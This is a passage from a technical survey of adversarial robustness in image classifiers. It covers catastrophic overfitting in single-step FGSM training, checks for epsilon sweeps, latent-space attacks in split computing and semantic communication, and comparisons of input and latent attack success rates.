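Plain FGSM scores above zero here only because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. Results for the random-start networks varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. GradAlign works but takes nearly three times as long as plain FGSM, and on Tiny ImageNet it took longer than PGD training. The best single-step methods come within a point of PGD in well under half the time. Pan and Yao also say these methods exceed PGD training, which is true when the PGD network doesn't use averaged weights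 and scores 44.3%. The single-step methods all used averaged weights, so the PGD row in the table is the fairer comparison.

Researchers still disagree about what triggers the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few "abnormal" training examples, whose loss falls when the single step should raise it, appear before the collapse. This is direct evidence that FGSM fails on some images before the network shows signs of collapse. The paper proposes penalising these examples. In Pan's compiled results, a version of this method worked on CIFAR-10 but averaged only 8.7% on Tiny ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so some runs probably still collapsed.

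Two other explanations concern what the network learns. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), a collapsing network loses features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to associate a hidden pattern with a particular answer. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation is the pattern that triggers the answer. The backdoor explanation is close to label leaking and would explain why FGSM accuracy jumps. Both explanations could be true along with the loss of gradient alignment, since all three describe the same event at different levels.

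While training a network on plain FGSM examples, Pan saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. In one such interval, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to zero. The averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness. Catastrophic overfitting, almost by definition, has little effect on a loss based on FGSM. The new finding is that no barrier of high loss separates the robust weights from the collapsed ones, so ordinary training can drift from one to the other.

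Pan resets the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Combined with extra loss terms, the resets gave 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, matching PGD training with about half the computation. None of the four runs collapsed, whereas two of four did without the resets. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets also can't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift as well.

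A change to the loss can help some methods without strengthening the attack. You and Lee replace the loss on the perturbed image with an upper bound. Let $f(x)$ be the vector of scores and $\Delta = f(x+r) - f(x)$ the change that a perturbation $r$ causes. Cross-entropy has a second derivative of at most 1/2 in any direction in the space of scores, which gives

$$J(f(x+r)) \le J(f(x)) + \Delta^\top \nabla_f J(f(x)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta\|_2^2 .$$

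Training on the right-hand side of the inequality penalises every change in the scores, including changes that don't yet raise the loss much. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2% to 47.0% for N-FGSM and from 45.8% to 47.3% for GradAlign, but lowered it from 43.3% to 38.5% for random-start training. You and Lee write that every other method improved, although one that starts from earlier perturbations slipped from 48.41% to 48.35% when the bound was used throughout training. The mixed results make sense because the inequality holds only for the perturbation $r$ that the attack supplies, so the bound does not cover harmful perturbations that the attack misses.

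### Fine-tuning a robust network

Single-step training is much more stable when the network is already robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) started from two image classifiers, Swin and ViT, that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They adapted the classifiers to five smaller datasets, training on either FGSM or seven-step PGD examples, and tested the results with PGD-10. At a perturbation strength of 8 levels, networks trained with FGSM were less accurate under attack than those trained with PGD, by an average of 1.39 points for Swin and 1.85 for ViT, but their training took a quarter of the time.

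They then raised epsilon on one dataset, Caltech256, with Swin. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, while linear probing trains only the last layer. The table gives accuracy under PGD-10 at the same epsilon as in training.

| Epsilon (levels) | Full, PGD | Full, FGSM | Probing, PGD | Probing, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.5% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 50.4% | 50.1% | 53.4% | 52.3% |
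| 16 | 34.5% | 24.5% | 31.1% | 27.2% |
| 24 | 2.9% | 9.1% | 17.8% | 11.9% |
| 32 | not tested | not tested | 10.9% | 5.0% |

With full fine-tuning, FGSM training began to overfit catastrophically at 12 levels, and at 24 neither attack produced a useful network. Linear probing never collapsed, even at 32 levels, but at that strength the network trained with FGSM classified only 5% of attacked images correctly. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that linear probing avoids collapse because it trains so few parameters, which limits how far the features can change.

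To find out why the gap widens, they compared the perturbations that FGSM and PGD produce for the linear-probing networks. As epsilon rose, the cosine similarity between the two perturbations fell, and so did the ratio of the loss under FGSM to the loss under PGD, which would be 1 if the attacks were equally strong. FGSM therefore becomes weaker relative to PGD at larger epsilons, even on networks with no sign of collapse. This supports using FGSM at 4 or 8 levels on such networks, but an FGSM sweep up to 32 would increasingly overstate their robustness.

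All of these results depend on the robust starting point. When Zhao and Bagchi trained a network from scratch on Caltech256 with FGSM at 8 levels, its accuracy under PGD ended near zero. That network also had a different design, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference.

### Checks on a sweep

The following checks catch most of these problems, some from the FGSM curve alone and others with a few extra runs.

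1. Accuracy should fall, or at least not rise, as epsilon grows. A rise means that FGSM missed perturbations that it had found at a smaller epsilon. The corrected count repairs the curve, but the uncorrected one should appear beside it, because the size of the rise shows how badly the steps overshoot.
2. Accuracy should reach chance level or lower at a large epsilon. Once epsilon is half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes its worst-case accuracy can't exceed 10%. If the FGSM curve is still at 40% there, at least 30 points of it are an illusion.
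3. Accuracy under attack should never exceed accuracy on clean images. If it does, label leaking is a likely cause, and computing the perturbations from the model's predictions will test for it.
4. PGD should fool the model on at least as many images as FGSM at every epsilon on the grid. If it does worse, it may have too few steps to cross the box, or the gradients may be misleading both attacks.
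5. Doubling the number of PGD steps should change the result very little. The network that scored 86% under three steps would fail this check immediately.
6. Perturbations borrowed from another model should do less damage than those computed from the model's own gradients. The 2014 maxout network, with error rates of 19.6% and 17.9%, fails this one narrowly.

Running AutoAttack at one or two values of epsilon is a useful addition, especially when the sweep compares training methods, because the SSAT network would probably appear robust on a PGD curve. Even a careful procedure can miss a collapse in robustness. One of Pan's networks kept high PGD accuracy on held-out images after losing its robustness on the test set.

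### When FGSM is a reasonable choice

FGSM does not need to be checked against a stronger attack on a two-label linear model, because there it finds the worst perturbation exactly. It is also enough to show that a model is vulnerable. If accuracy drops to 5% under FGSM with a perturbation of 2 levels, a stronger attack can only lower it further.

Using FGSM to compare models is harder to justify. At small epsilons, and on networks whose loss is close to linear over the step, FGSM and PGD give similar results, and an evaluator can confirm this by running PGD on a few hundred images for each model. If the gap between the two attacks is about the same for every model, the full FGSM sweep gives a fair ranking with far less computation. For a grid of ten epsilons, FGSM takes one gradient computation per image and PGD-50-10 takes 5,000. If the gap differs by more than the models' FGSM scores do,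 the ranking has to come from PGD or AutoAttack. Networks trained on single-step adversarial examples always need the stronger test, because catastrophic overfitting produces high FGSM scores.

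## Taking the same step in a latent space

FGSM needs only a vector, a loss and the gradient of one with respect to the other, so the vector doesn't have to be an image. Let $g$ now stand for the encoder and $f$ for the head, so that an input has the latent representation $z = g(x)$ and the model's output is $f(z)$. Latent-space FGSM is

$$z_{adv} = z + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_z J(f(z), y)\big).$$

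The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the encoder on $x$ and store $z$.
2. Treat $z$ as a free variable, as if it had not come from $x$.
3. Run the head on $z$, compute the loss, and backpropagate through the head only, stopping at $z$.
4. Add epsilon times the sign of the gradient.
5. Run the head on the result and record the prediction.

Because the altered vector never passes through the encoder, a sweep over many values of epsilon runs the encoder only once. This takes less compute than an input-space sweep, particularly if the head is small.

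We can split the toy cat classifier from the first section into an encoder and a head. Let the encoder compute $z_1 = 3x_1 + 2x_4$ and $z_2 = 2x_2 + x_3$, and let the head compute the score $s = z_1 - z_2 + 0.6$. The model as a whole is unchanged, so the cat image still scores 0.32. The table shows both attacks at epsilon 0.1, without clipping.

| Attack | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Score | Probability of "cat" |
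|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 2.08 | 0.32 | 0.579 |
| Latent-space FGSM | 1.70 | 2.18 | 0.12 | 0.530 |
| Input-space FGSM | 1.30 | 2.38 | −0.48 | 0.382 |

The input attack changes the answer to "dog" and the latent attack doesn't. The label flips at an input epsilon of 0.04 and a latent epsilon of 0.16. This fourfold gap comes entirely from the encoder's weights, so it doesn't show that the latent representation is four times as robust. A step of 0.1 moves $z_1$ by 0.5 when taken on the input, but by only 0.1 when taken in the latent space.

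The earlier theory carries over with the head in place of the whole model. To first order, the step raises the loss by $\epsilon\|\nabla_z J\|_1$, and it finds the worst perturbation in the box exactly when the head is linear and there are two labels. Many heads are a single linear layer, which makes the latent problem easy even with more labels. If label $j$ has the score $s_j = w_j^\top z + b_j$, the smallest latent epsilon that produces an error on a correctly classified input is

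$$\epsilon^* = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{s_y - s_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|_1},$$

counting a tie as an error. An evaluator with a linear head can compute this directly and doesn't need PGD or AutoAttack.

### Three operations called latent attacks

The procedure above alters $z$ and runs the head on the result. Papers also use "latent attack" for altering $z$ and decoding it into a new input, and for altering $x$ so that $z$ changes. Each operation suits a different attacker, and epsilon doesn't limit the same thing in all three.

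| Operation | What epsilon limits | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alter $z$, run the head | Latent coordinates | Access to $z$ between encoder and head, and the head's parameters |
| Alter $z$, decode it into an input | Latent coordinates | A generative model, and a way to submit inputs |
| Alter $x$ so that $z$ moves | Input coordinates | Ordinary input access, and the encoder's parameters |

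An attacker can alter $z$ directly when the encoder and the head run on different machines. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, study a phone that runs the first layers of a network and sends the latent representation over a wireless link to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker who intercepts the link can perturb $z$ before it reaches the server. Zhang and colleagues use gradient attacks only when the attacker has full access to the model, because latent representations differ between models and an attacker without that access might have to train a great many substitute models.

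The same vulnerability exists in semantic communication, which replaces conventional coding with neural networks and transmits a latent representation. *Is Semantic Communications Secure?* (2022) considers using FGSM to perturb the image at the transmitter and adding a small perturbation to the radio signal at the receiver. In *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay* (2026), the attacker is the relay that forwards the signal. It generates the perturbation in one forward pass of a network trained beforehand on varying channel conditions, rather than computing a gradient for each message. The attack lowered accuracy on the receiver's task by up to 89.42% relative to no attack.

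Researchers also alter $z$ to find out which part of a model is fragile, without modeling a real attacker. *Where to Defend?* (2026) uses PGD at three points in a system that transmits text: after the embedding, after three Transformer layers, and after a compression stage that reduces each token from 128 numbers to 16. In each case, only the later parts of the system run on the perturbed vector. The radio channel in that study adds noise but no adversarial perturbation, so the results describe how fragile the layers are rather than the threat of an attack over the air.

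Decoding requires a generator $G$ that turns a latent vector $z$ into an image. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) encodes a photograph with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, adjusts $z$ to raise a classifier's loss, and submits the decoded image. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a similar update, $z \leftarrow z + \eta \nabla_z f(G(z))$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $f$ is the whole image classifier, to find which changes to an image would change the classifier's output. Taking a single step along the sign of that gradient gives an FGSM version. The generator usually doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so the image has changed somewhat even at an epsilon of zero. A robustness curve for this operation should therefore start from the accuracy on decoded but unattacked images, so that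 errors caused by the autoencoder aren't attributed to the attack.

The last operation is an ordinary input attack with a different loss. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attack detectors that recognise a generated image by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs it. Their "latent space attack" changes the pixels by $r$ to maximise $\|g(x) - g(x+r)\|_2$, with each pixel's change capped at between 1 and 10 levels out of 255. Plain FGSM can't optimise this loss because the distance is at its minimum, zero, at the original image, so there is no uphill gradient to take the sign of. They instead start from a random point within the cap and take 20 steps.

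An attacker can also move $z$ towards that of a chosen image. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that changes one image until its activations at some layer match those of another. Zhang and colleagues call such attacks "latent-aware" and distinguish them from their own, because latent-aware attacks use the latent representation only to guide changes to the input.

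Surveys sometimes group these operations together. The category of latent-space attacks in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) includes an attack on decoded images, an attack that uses latent gradients to change pixels, and a training method that perturbs hidden layers. The diagram of the category shows only the version with a decoder. The survey also says that LatentPoison, the attack on decoded images, keeps images visually faithful to the originals, although its purpose was to change them visibly.

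### Attacks on a decoder

In *LatentPoison*, Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017) imagined a sender who encodes a photograph of a face, a receiver who decodes it, and an attacker between them. The target here is the receiver's decoder, so the attacker needs access to the link, as in split computing. The encoder and decoder formed a variational autoencoder (VAE), which represents each image as a random draw around a computed mean and is trained to keep the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution.

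The attack turns a smiling face into an unsmiling one, or the reverse. Creswell and colleagues learned one vector, $\Delta z$, that works for almost any face. They found it by minimising a classifier's loss for the opposite label plus a penalty on the size of $\Delta z$. An attacker can prepare such a vector in advance and add it to every message, whereas FGSM, which they didn't use, needs a new gradient for each one.

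When Creswell and colleagues attacked a VAE trained without labels, using an L2 penalty, the classifier gave the faces with added smiles an average confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for reconstructions of people who were really smiling. For removed smiles, the figures were 0.95 and 0.85. The attack worked, but they point out that the excess confidence might give it away. A receiver looking at a single tampered face would see nothing wrong, because it is a plausible picture of a different expression. This is nearly the opposite of an input-space adversarial example, which the model classifies differently even though it looks unchanged to a person.

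In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) used signed gradients to attack VAEs whose latent vectors had 10 numbers for MNIST, 30 for Fashion-MNIST and 128 for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. They measured how much the decoded images deteriorated. The targeted version of the attack was meant to make the decoder output a completely black image, and on MNIST it almost succeeded at an epsilon of 1.

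Their attack is PGD with up to ten steps of size 1, so on MNIST, where epsilon never exceeded 1, a single step could reach the limit. The attack behaves like FGSM repeated at full strength. It is less clear what the limit means, because Lu and Chen define epsilon as a Euclidean distance but the update clips a signed step. If the clipping applies to each coordinate, an epsilon of 1 allows a Euclidean distance of up to $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, on MNIST and about 11.3 on CelebA. They also assume that the attacker can query the decoder but doesn't know its structure. Such an attacker couldn't backpropagate through the decoder and would have to estimate the gradient from many queries.

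### Latent epsilon has no natural unit

Lu and Chen remark that the strength of their attack "no longer represents the scale of the image pixels". The scale of a latent representation is also arbitrary. If we multiply the encoder's outputs by 10 and divide the head's weights by 10, every score stays the same, since $(w/10)^\top(10z) = w^\top z$, and so does every prediction. But each latent coordinate is now ten times as large, and FGSM needs ten times the epsilon to have the same effect.

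Suppose the latent representation has 64 coordinates, the head is linear with each weight either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, and an input's score is 2, with the boundary at 0. The L1 norm of the weights is 6.4, so the label flips at a perturbation strength of $2/6.4 = 0.3125$. The table gives the same calculation after two kinds of rescaling.

| Encoder | L1 norm of head weights | Epsilon that flips the label |
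|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.4 | 0.3125 |
| All 64 outputs multiplied by 10 | 0.64 | 3.125 |
| 32 of the outputs multiplied by 10 | 3.52 | 0.568 |

At an epsilon of 1, FGSM makes the original model misclassify this input, while the fully rescaled model still classifies it correctly, even though the two models give the same output for every image. Rescaling the latent space can therefore shift a latent robustness curve along the epsilon axis by any factor without changing the function the model computes.

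Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) shows that scaling one layer of a ReLU network up by any positive factor and the next layer down by the same factor therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Two training runs can settle at different scales without anyone editing the networks, and training against a fixed latent epsilon even favors larger activations.

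Rescaling also affects attacks on inputs. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) shows that rescaling the variables of a linear regression does not change its ordinary error but does change its error under an attack of fixed size. Images, however, all start with the same 256 brightness levels, so a reader who knows how a model preprocesses its inputs can convert epsilon back to levels. The activations of two encoders have no such common scale.

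A remedy is to measure each step in standard deviations. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of latent coordinate $i$ over a set of ordinary inputs, and use the attack

$$z_{adv,i} = z_i + c\,\sigma_i \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{z} J\big)_i ,$$

where $c$ replaces epsilon. In other words, the quantity to report is epsilon divided by the coordinate's standard deviation. In the example, let every $\sigma_i$ be 0.5. The label flips at $c = 2/(64 \times 0.1 \times 0.5) = 0.625$. After rescaling, the weights are 0.01 and the standard deviations are 5, and the answer is again 0.625. It also stays at 0.625 when only half the coordinates are rescaled.

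This doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. If the latent layer has no ReLU, rotating the latent space and the head's weights together also leaves the predictions unchanged. The 64 weights of 0.1 have a Euclidean length of 0.8, and a suitable rotation puts all of that length on one coordinate. The L1 norm then drops from 6.4 to 0.8, and the epsilon needed rises from 0.3125 to 2.5. If the coordinates were uncorrelated with equal variances, their standard deviations stay at 0.5, so $c$ also rises eightfold, from 0.625 to 5. An attack limited in the L2 norm needs a length of 2.5 both before and after the rotation. This is a good argument for using L2 in latent spaces, where a single coordinate often isn't a meaningful unit in the way a pixel is in an image.

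Researchers have dealt with scale in several ways. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) sets a separate step size for each layer. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) limits perturbations to a fixed proportion of the size of the activations when it compares layers. It also tried multiplying perturbations by each coordinate's standard deviation within a batch, and found no clear difference in the trained models. That result comes from training one kind of network, where the experimenter can tune epsilon, so it doesn't show that unscaled epsilons are comparable between two different encoders.

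In a few systems, the latent scale has a physical or statistical meaning. The attack in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (2026) minimizes the power, or squared L2 norm, of the perturbation to a received radio signal needed to spoil the decoded image. Multiplying that encoder's output by 10 would take 100 times the transmitting power, so its scale is not arbitrary. A VAE's scale is less firmly fixed, but its latent vectors should roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so an epsilon of 1 is about one standard deviation. Epsilon can also be compared with the noise in the encoder's random draws, which the decoder has learned to tolerate.

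### An exchange rate between the two epsilons

The gradients can be used to convert between input and latent epsilon. The conversion rate below is derived from the first-order formula for FGSM. It is not a published result, and no experiment cited here has tested it.

Write $v = \nabla_z J$ for the latent gradient and $A$ for the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the rate at which latent coordinate $i$ changes with input coordinate $j$. By the chain rule, the input gradient is $\nabla_x J = A^\top v$. The two attacks raise the loss, to first order, by

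$$\epsilon_x \|A^\top v\|_1 \quad\text{(input)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon_z \|v\|_1 \quad\text{(latent)}.$$

Setting these equal gives

$$\frac{\epsilon_z}{\epsilon_x} = \frac{\|A^\top v\|_1}{\|v\|_1} = \rho .$$

An input attack of strength $\epsilon_x$ is equivalent to a latent attack of strength $\rho\,\epsilon_x$. Evaluators don't need to compute $A$ explicitly. One backward pass from the loss to the input yields both $v$ and $A^\top v$, because it passes through $z$.

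In the toy model, the L1 norm is 0.841 for $v$ and 3.365 for the input gradient, so $\rho$ is 4. A latent epsilon of 0.4 should therefore match an input epsilon of 0.1. Both bring the score to $0.32 - 0.8 = -0.48$, the value in the earlier table. The match is exact because this encoder is linear and both attacks affect the loss through the same score. The rate $\rho$ also accounts for the rescaling problem. Multiplying the encoder's output by 10 multiplies $A$ by 10 and divides $v$ by 10, so $A^\top v$ stays the same and $\rho$ becomes ten times as large.

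If an experiment uses the same epsilon in both spaces, then to first order the latent attack is weaker when $\rho$ is above 1 and stronger when $\rho$ is below 1. Experimental comparisons of the two spaces, including those of Zhang and colleagues, set the epsilons equal under the L-infinity norm. Without knowing $\rho$, a reader can't tell a robust latent representation from one with large activations.

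Two steps with the same gain can perturb the latent vector differently. In the toy example, the input step of 0.1 moves the latent vector by $(-0.5, +0.3)$, while the matching latent step moves it by $(-0.4, +0.4)$. To first order, an input step can move latent coordinate $i$ by at most $\epsilon_x \sum_j |A_{ij}|$, so a latent box that contains every such move needs an epsilon of at least $\epsilon_x$ times the largest of these row sums. The toy encoder's row sums are 5 and 3, so the box needs an epsilon of 0.5 instead of 0.4.

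Because the rate relies on a linear approximation, it holds only for steps short enough that neither gradient changes much. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that gradients change greatly along the FGSM path, which suggests that the rate may hold only over a narrow range of step sizes in deep networks. The rate also varies from one input to another, so a study should report its median and spread over the test set. It would be meaningless for a network with masked gradients.

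*LatentStealth* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of approximation in the other direction, from the latent space to the pixels. It adds Gaussian noise, scaled by 0.05, to the latent vector of a VAE and decodes the result into an image that misleads a human pose estimation system. If $J_G$ is the decoder's Jacobian and $\delta$ is the latent noise, the pixels change by approximately $J_G\,\delta$. The method keeps the noise small so that the approximation holds and the change stays invisible. It then refines the perturbation on the pixels, because repeated backpropagation through the decoder takes a lot of computation.

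### No viewer, no range and no matching input

An L-infinity limit on pixels is a rough measure of what a person would notice. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* says that the ideal measure would be how easily a human observer could see the change, and that researchers use norms because they lack such a measure. People don't look at latent vectors, so a norm on them has no human perception to approximate, and epsilon has no natural upper limit. A sweep over pixel perturbations can reasonably end when the picture is no longer recognisable, but a latent sweep can continue until the head outputs nonsense, with nothing in the numbers to show that it has gone too far. Lu and Chen tried to show the size of their perturbations by plotting the average change in each coordinate for MNIST, but with 30 or 128 coordinates they had to project the vectors onto a plane.

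Clipping is also a problem. Pixel values lie between 0 and 255, but Zhang and colleagues note that latent values have no explicit bound beyond the range of the computer's number format. Some layers have a partial bound. The output of a ReLU is never negative, and often many of its values are exactly zero. A signed step moves nearly all of those zeros to plus or minus epsilon. An evaluator can clip the negative values back to zero, and a server can reject any vector it receives that has a negative entry. A paper that attacks a ReLU layer should say whether it clips negative values, for the same reason that input-space papers should report clipping.

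Even a vector with plausible values may not correspond to any input. Zhang and colleagues report that the first feature map they attack in VGG16, an image classifier, has 5.33 times as many numbers as the image. Images can map to at most a thin surface in a space that large, so a signed step from that surface will almost certainly leave it. Deep in the network, the feature map has a third as many numbers as the image, so this counting argument no longer applies, though the encoder may still never reach some regions. Lu and Chen describe a related weakness in VAEs, whose latent spaces can have holes where the decoder had no training data and produces bad images.

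How much this matters depends on what the attacker can access. An attacker who intercepts $z$ can send the server any vector, so a point with no matching input is a real threat. If the model only ever receives images, some of the errors that latent-space FGSM finds cannot be caused by any image. An evaluator could check a sample of them by searching for an image whose latent representation is close to $z_{adv}$, using the method of Sabour and colleagues. Failure to find one would be weak evidence that none exists, since the search may have missed it.

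Some attackers avoid unreachable points. The interceptor in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to create a picture with a meaning it chooses, and then encodes that picture. The resulting vector is a valid latent representation, statistically consistent with those of the legitimate encoder. The change can be any size, so an epsilon limit wouldn't describe this attack.

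Zhang and colleagues defend norm limits by pointing to cybersecurity and wireless communication, where researchers use them even though no person inspects the data. They argue that such limits represent a worst case. But an attack finds the worst case within a limit that someone has chosen, and this argument gives no basis for choosing its size.

A statistical outlier detector could take the place of the missing viewer. An evaluator could fit one to clean latent vectors, then run it on vectors attacked at each epsilon in a sweep. The upper end of the curve could be the epsilon at which the detector begins to flag attacked vectors more often than clean ones. Running it on clean vectors with random noise of the same size added would show whether it responds to the perturbation's direction or only to its size. The upper end would still depend on the detector, since a stronger one might flag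 smaller perturbations.

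## Experiments that attack inputs and latent representations side by side

In a 2025 study of split computing in *Computer Networks*, Zhang and colleagues tested FGSM on one ImageNet network at an epsilon of 0.01. The attack fooled the network on 86.9% of images when it altered the pixels, and on 17.9% when it altered a latent representation. The study also offers a proof that latent representations are harder to attack. The size of the gap depends on the choice of attack and on what 0.01 means in each space.

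### Ten attacks with the same epsilon

Zhang and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 ImageNet validation images that it classified correctly. The attack success rate is the share of these images that an attack makes the network misclassify. The network in the table, ResNet152-fc, is a 152-layer image classifier with an added layer, called a bottleneck, that compresses the latent representation before a phone sends it to a server. PGD appears twice because Zhang and colleagues ran it under two norms.

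| Attack | Norm | What the attacker uses | Success on inputs | Success on latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | Gradients | 86.9% | 17.9% |
| BIM | L-infinity | Gradients | 100% | 40.5% |
| MIM | L-infinity | Gradients | 100% | 37.5% |
| PGD | L-infinity | Gradients | 97.8% | 19.6% |
| NES | L-infinity | Scores | 89.1% | 46.7% |
| N-Attack | L-infinity | Scores | 97.2% | 61.8% |
| Square | L-infinity | Scores | 86.6% | 8.2% |
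| PGD | L2 | Gradients | 99.6% | 60.3% |
| EVO | L2 | Final label | 49.2% | 1.1% |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | Final label | 54.1% | 22.8% |
| Triangle | L2 | Final label | 96.5% | 8.5% |

BIM repeats small signed steps, and MIM adds momentum to them. Every attack succeeded less often on latents than on raw inputs, by 57 percentage points on average and 88 at most.

FGSM fooled the network 69 points more often on inputs than on latents, but it underestimated the network's vulnerability much more in the latent space. N-Attack, which sees only the network's scores, fooled it on 61.8% of latents under the same L-infinity limit, so FGSM missed possible errors on at least 44% of the images. On inputs, FGSM missed about 13%, since BIM and MIM fooled the network every time. Comparing the best L-infinity attack in each space reduces the gap to 38 points.

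An attack that doesn't use gradients also did better than all four L-infinity attacks that do, which is odd. Misleading gradients or badly chosen step sizes could explain this. In a later experiment on what appears to be the same network, N-Attack reached only 47.1% at this epsilon. That drop is far larger than the variation of two or three points that Zhang and colleagues mention, though 47.1% is still above BIM's 40.5%.

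For the L2 attacks, epsilon is the mean squared change per coordinate, so an epsilon of 0.01 permits a root-mean-square change of 0.1. That is ten times the largest change the L-infinity attacks could make to any coordinate. The average of 57 points covers both kinds of attack.

On an ordinary ResNet50 at a perturbation strength of 0.003, L-infinity PGD succeeded on 92.9% of inputs and 62.9% of latents. Zhang and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack, with a different loss and 100 steps, and it succeeded on 100% of both. If that result holds, the 30-point gap reflects the choice of attack rather than a difference between inputs and latents. But on a ResNet50 trained with the fast method of Wong and colleagues, the same change raised the success rate on inputs from 7.9% to 97.4%, while the rate on latents reached 28.3%. Such a large jump on inputs, in a network trained to resist these attacks,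 needs an independent check that the new attack stayed within its perturbation limit.

### Narrower bottlenecks and deeper splits

Adding a bottleneck greatly reduced the success of latent attacks but had little effect on input attacks. Under L-infinity PGD at 0.003, the latent success rate fell from 62.9% to 2.2% for ResNet50, from 42.7% to 5.0% for ResNet152 and from 50.3% to 1.6% for VGG16. The input rates fell by less than six percentage points.

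Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smaller dimension of the latent space. They tested this by comparing the original ResNet152 with versions that have 12 and 3 channels at the bottleneck. This sweep did not include FGSM. The table gives success rates on latents.

| Attack | Network | Epsilon 0.003 | Epsilon 0.01 | Epsilon 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | Original | 68.7% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
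| MIM | 12 channels | 11.8% | 34.2% | 79.5% |
| MIM | 3 channels | 10.8% | 37.7% | 75.0% |
| N-Attack | Original | 36.3% | 84.5% | 98.6% |
| N-Attack | 12 channels | 17.8% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| N-Attack | 3 channels | 27.8% | 60.3% | 90.7% |
| Sign-OPT (L2) | Original | 13.9% | 35.6% | 44.4% |
| Sign-OPT (L2) | 12 channels | 7.1% | 22.8% | 38.2% |
| Sign-OPT (L2) | 3 channels | 15.3% | 34.5% | 44.4% |
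| PGD (L2) | Original | 78.2% | 78.3% | 78.1% |
| PGD (L2) | 12 channels | 59.7% | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| PGD (L2) | 3 channels | 79.6% | 79.6% | 79.7% |

The network with 12 channels did better than the original under every attack, and except under PGD its advantage was largest at an epsilon of 0.01. Under MIM the advantage was 57 points at 0.003, 65 at 0.01 and 20 at 0.03. Cutting the channels to 3 gave no further benefit and usually made the network more vulnerable. Accuracy on unattacked images also fell, from 77.47% to 70.01%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that compression helps only while the network still generalises well. A simpler explanation is that a less accurate network has smaller margins even on the images it classifies correctly. The PGD results are weak evidence about the effect of epsilon, because a tenfold increase changed each network's rate by less than a point, and the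 attack probably didn't use the full perturbation it was allowed.

The improvement from the original network to 12 channels may come from larger activations rather than the number of channels. A bottleneck is a newly trained layer, and nothing constrains the scale of its outputs. If its activations are larger than those of the layer it replaces, the same epsilon is a weaker attack.

Attacking at different depths gives a similar pattern. The next table shows L-infinity PGD on ResNet152 without a bottleneck, applied either to the image or to the output of one of the five blocks of layers.

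| Epsilon | Input | First block | Third block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.006 | 96.9% | 90.5% | 76.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.009 | 98.4% | 96.9% | 92.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.012 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

At a perturbation strength of 0.003, the third block looks twice as hard to attack as the image, but at 0.015 the two are within a point of each other. If size alone determined how easy a target is to attack, the first block's output would be the easiest in the table, because it has 5.33 times as many numbers as the image. Only the last block remains hard to attack at every strength. ResNet152 averages that block's output over positions and applies one linear layer, so an evaluator could use the exact formula for linear heads from the previous section to replace the PGD figures in that column with the true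 ones.

### A proof about information, not epsilon

The proof uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the amount that knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. Let $Y$ be the label, $X$ the image and $\tilde X$ the attacked image. The encoder $g$ turns $\tilde X$ into $g(\tilde X)$, while $\tilde Z$ is a latent vector that the attacker has altered directly. Zhang and colleagues define an attack's distortion as the label information lost on the way to the latent representation:

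$$D_{input} = I(\tilde X;Y) - I(g(\tilde X);Y), \qquad D_{latent} = I(X;Y) - I(\tilde Z;Y).$$

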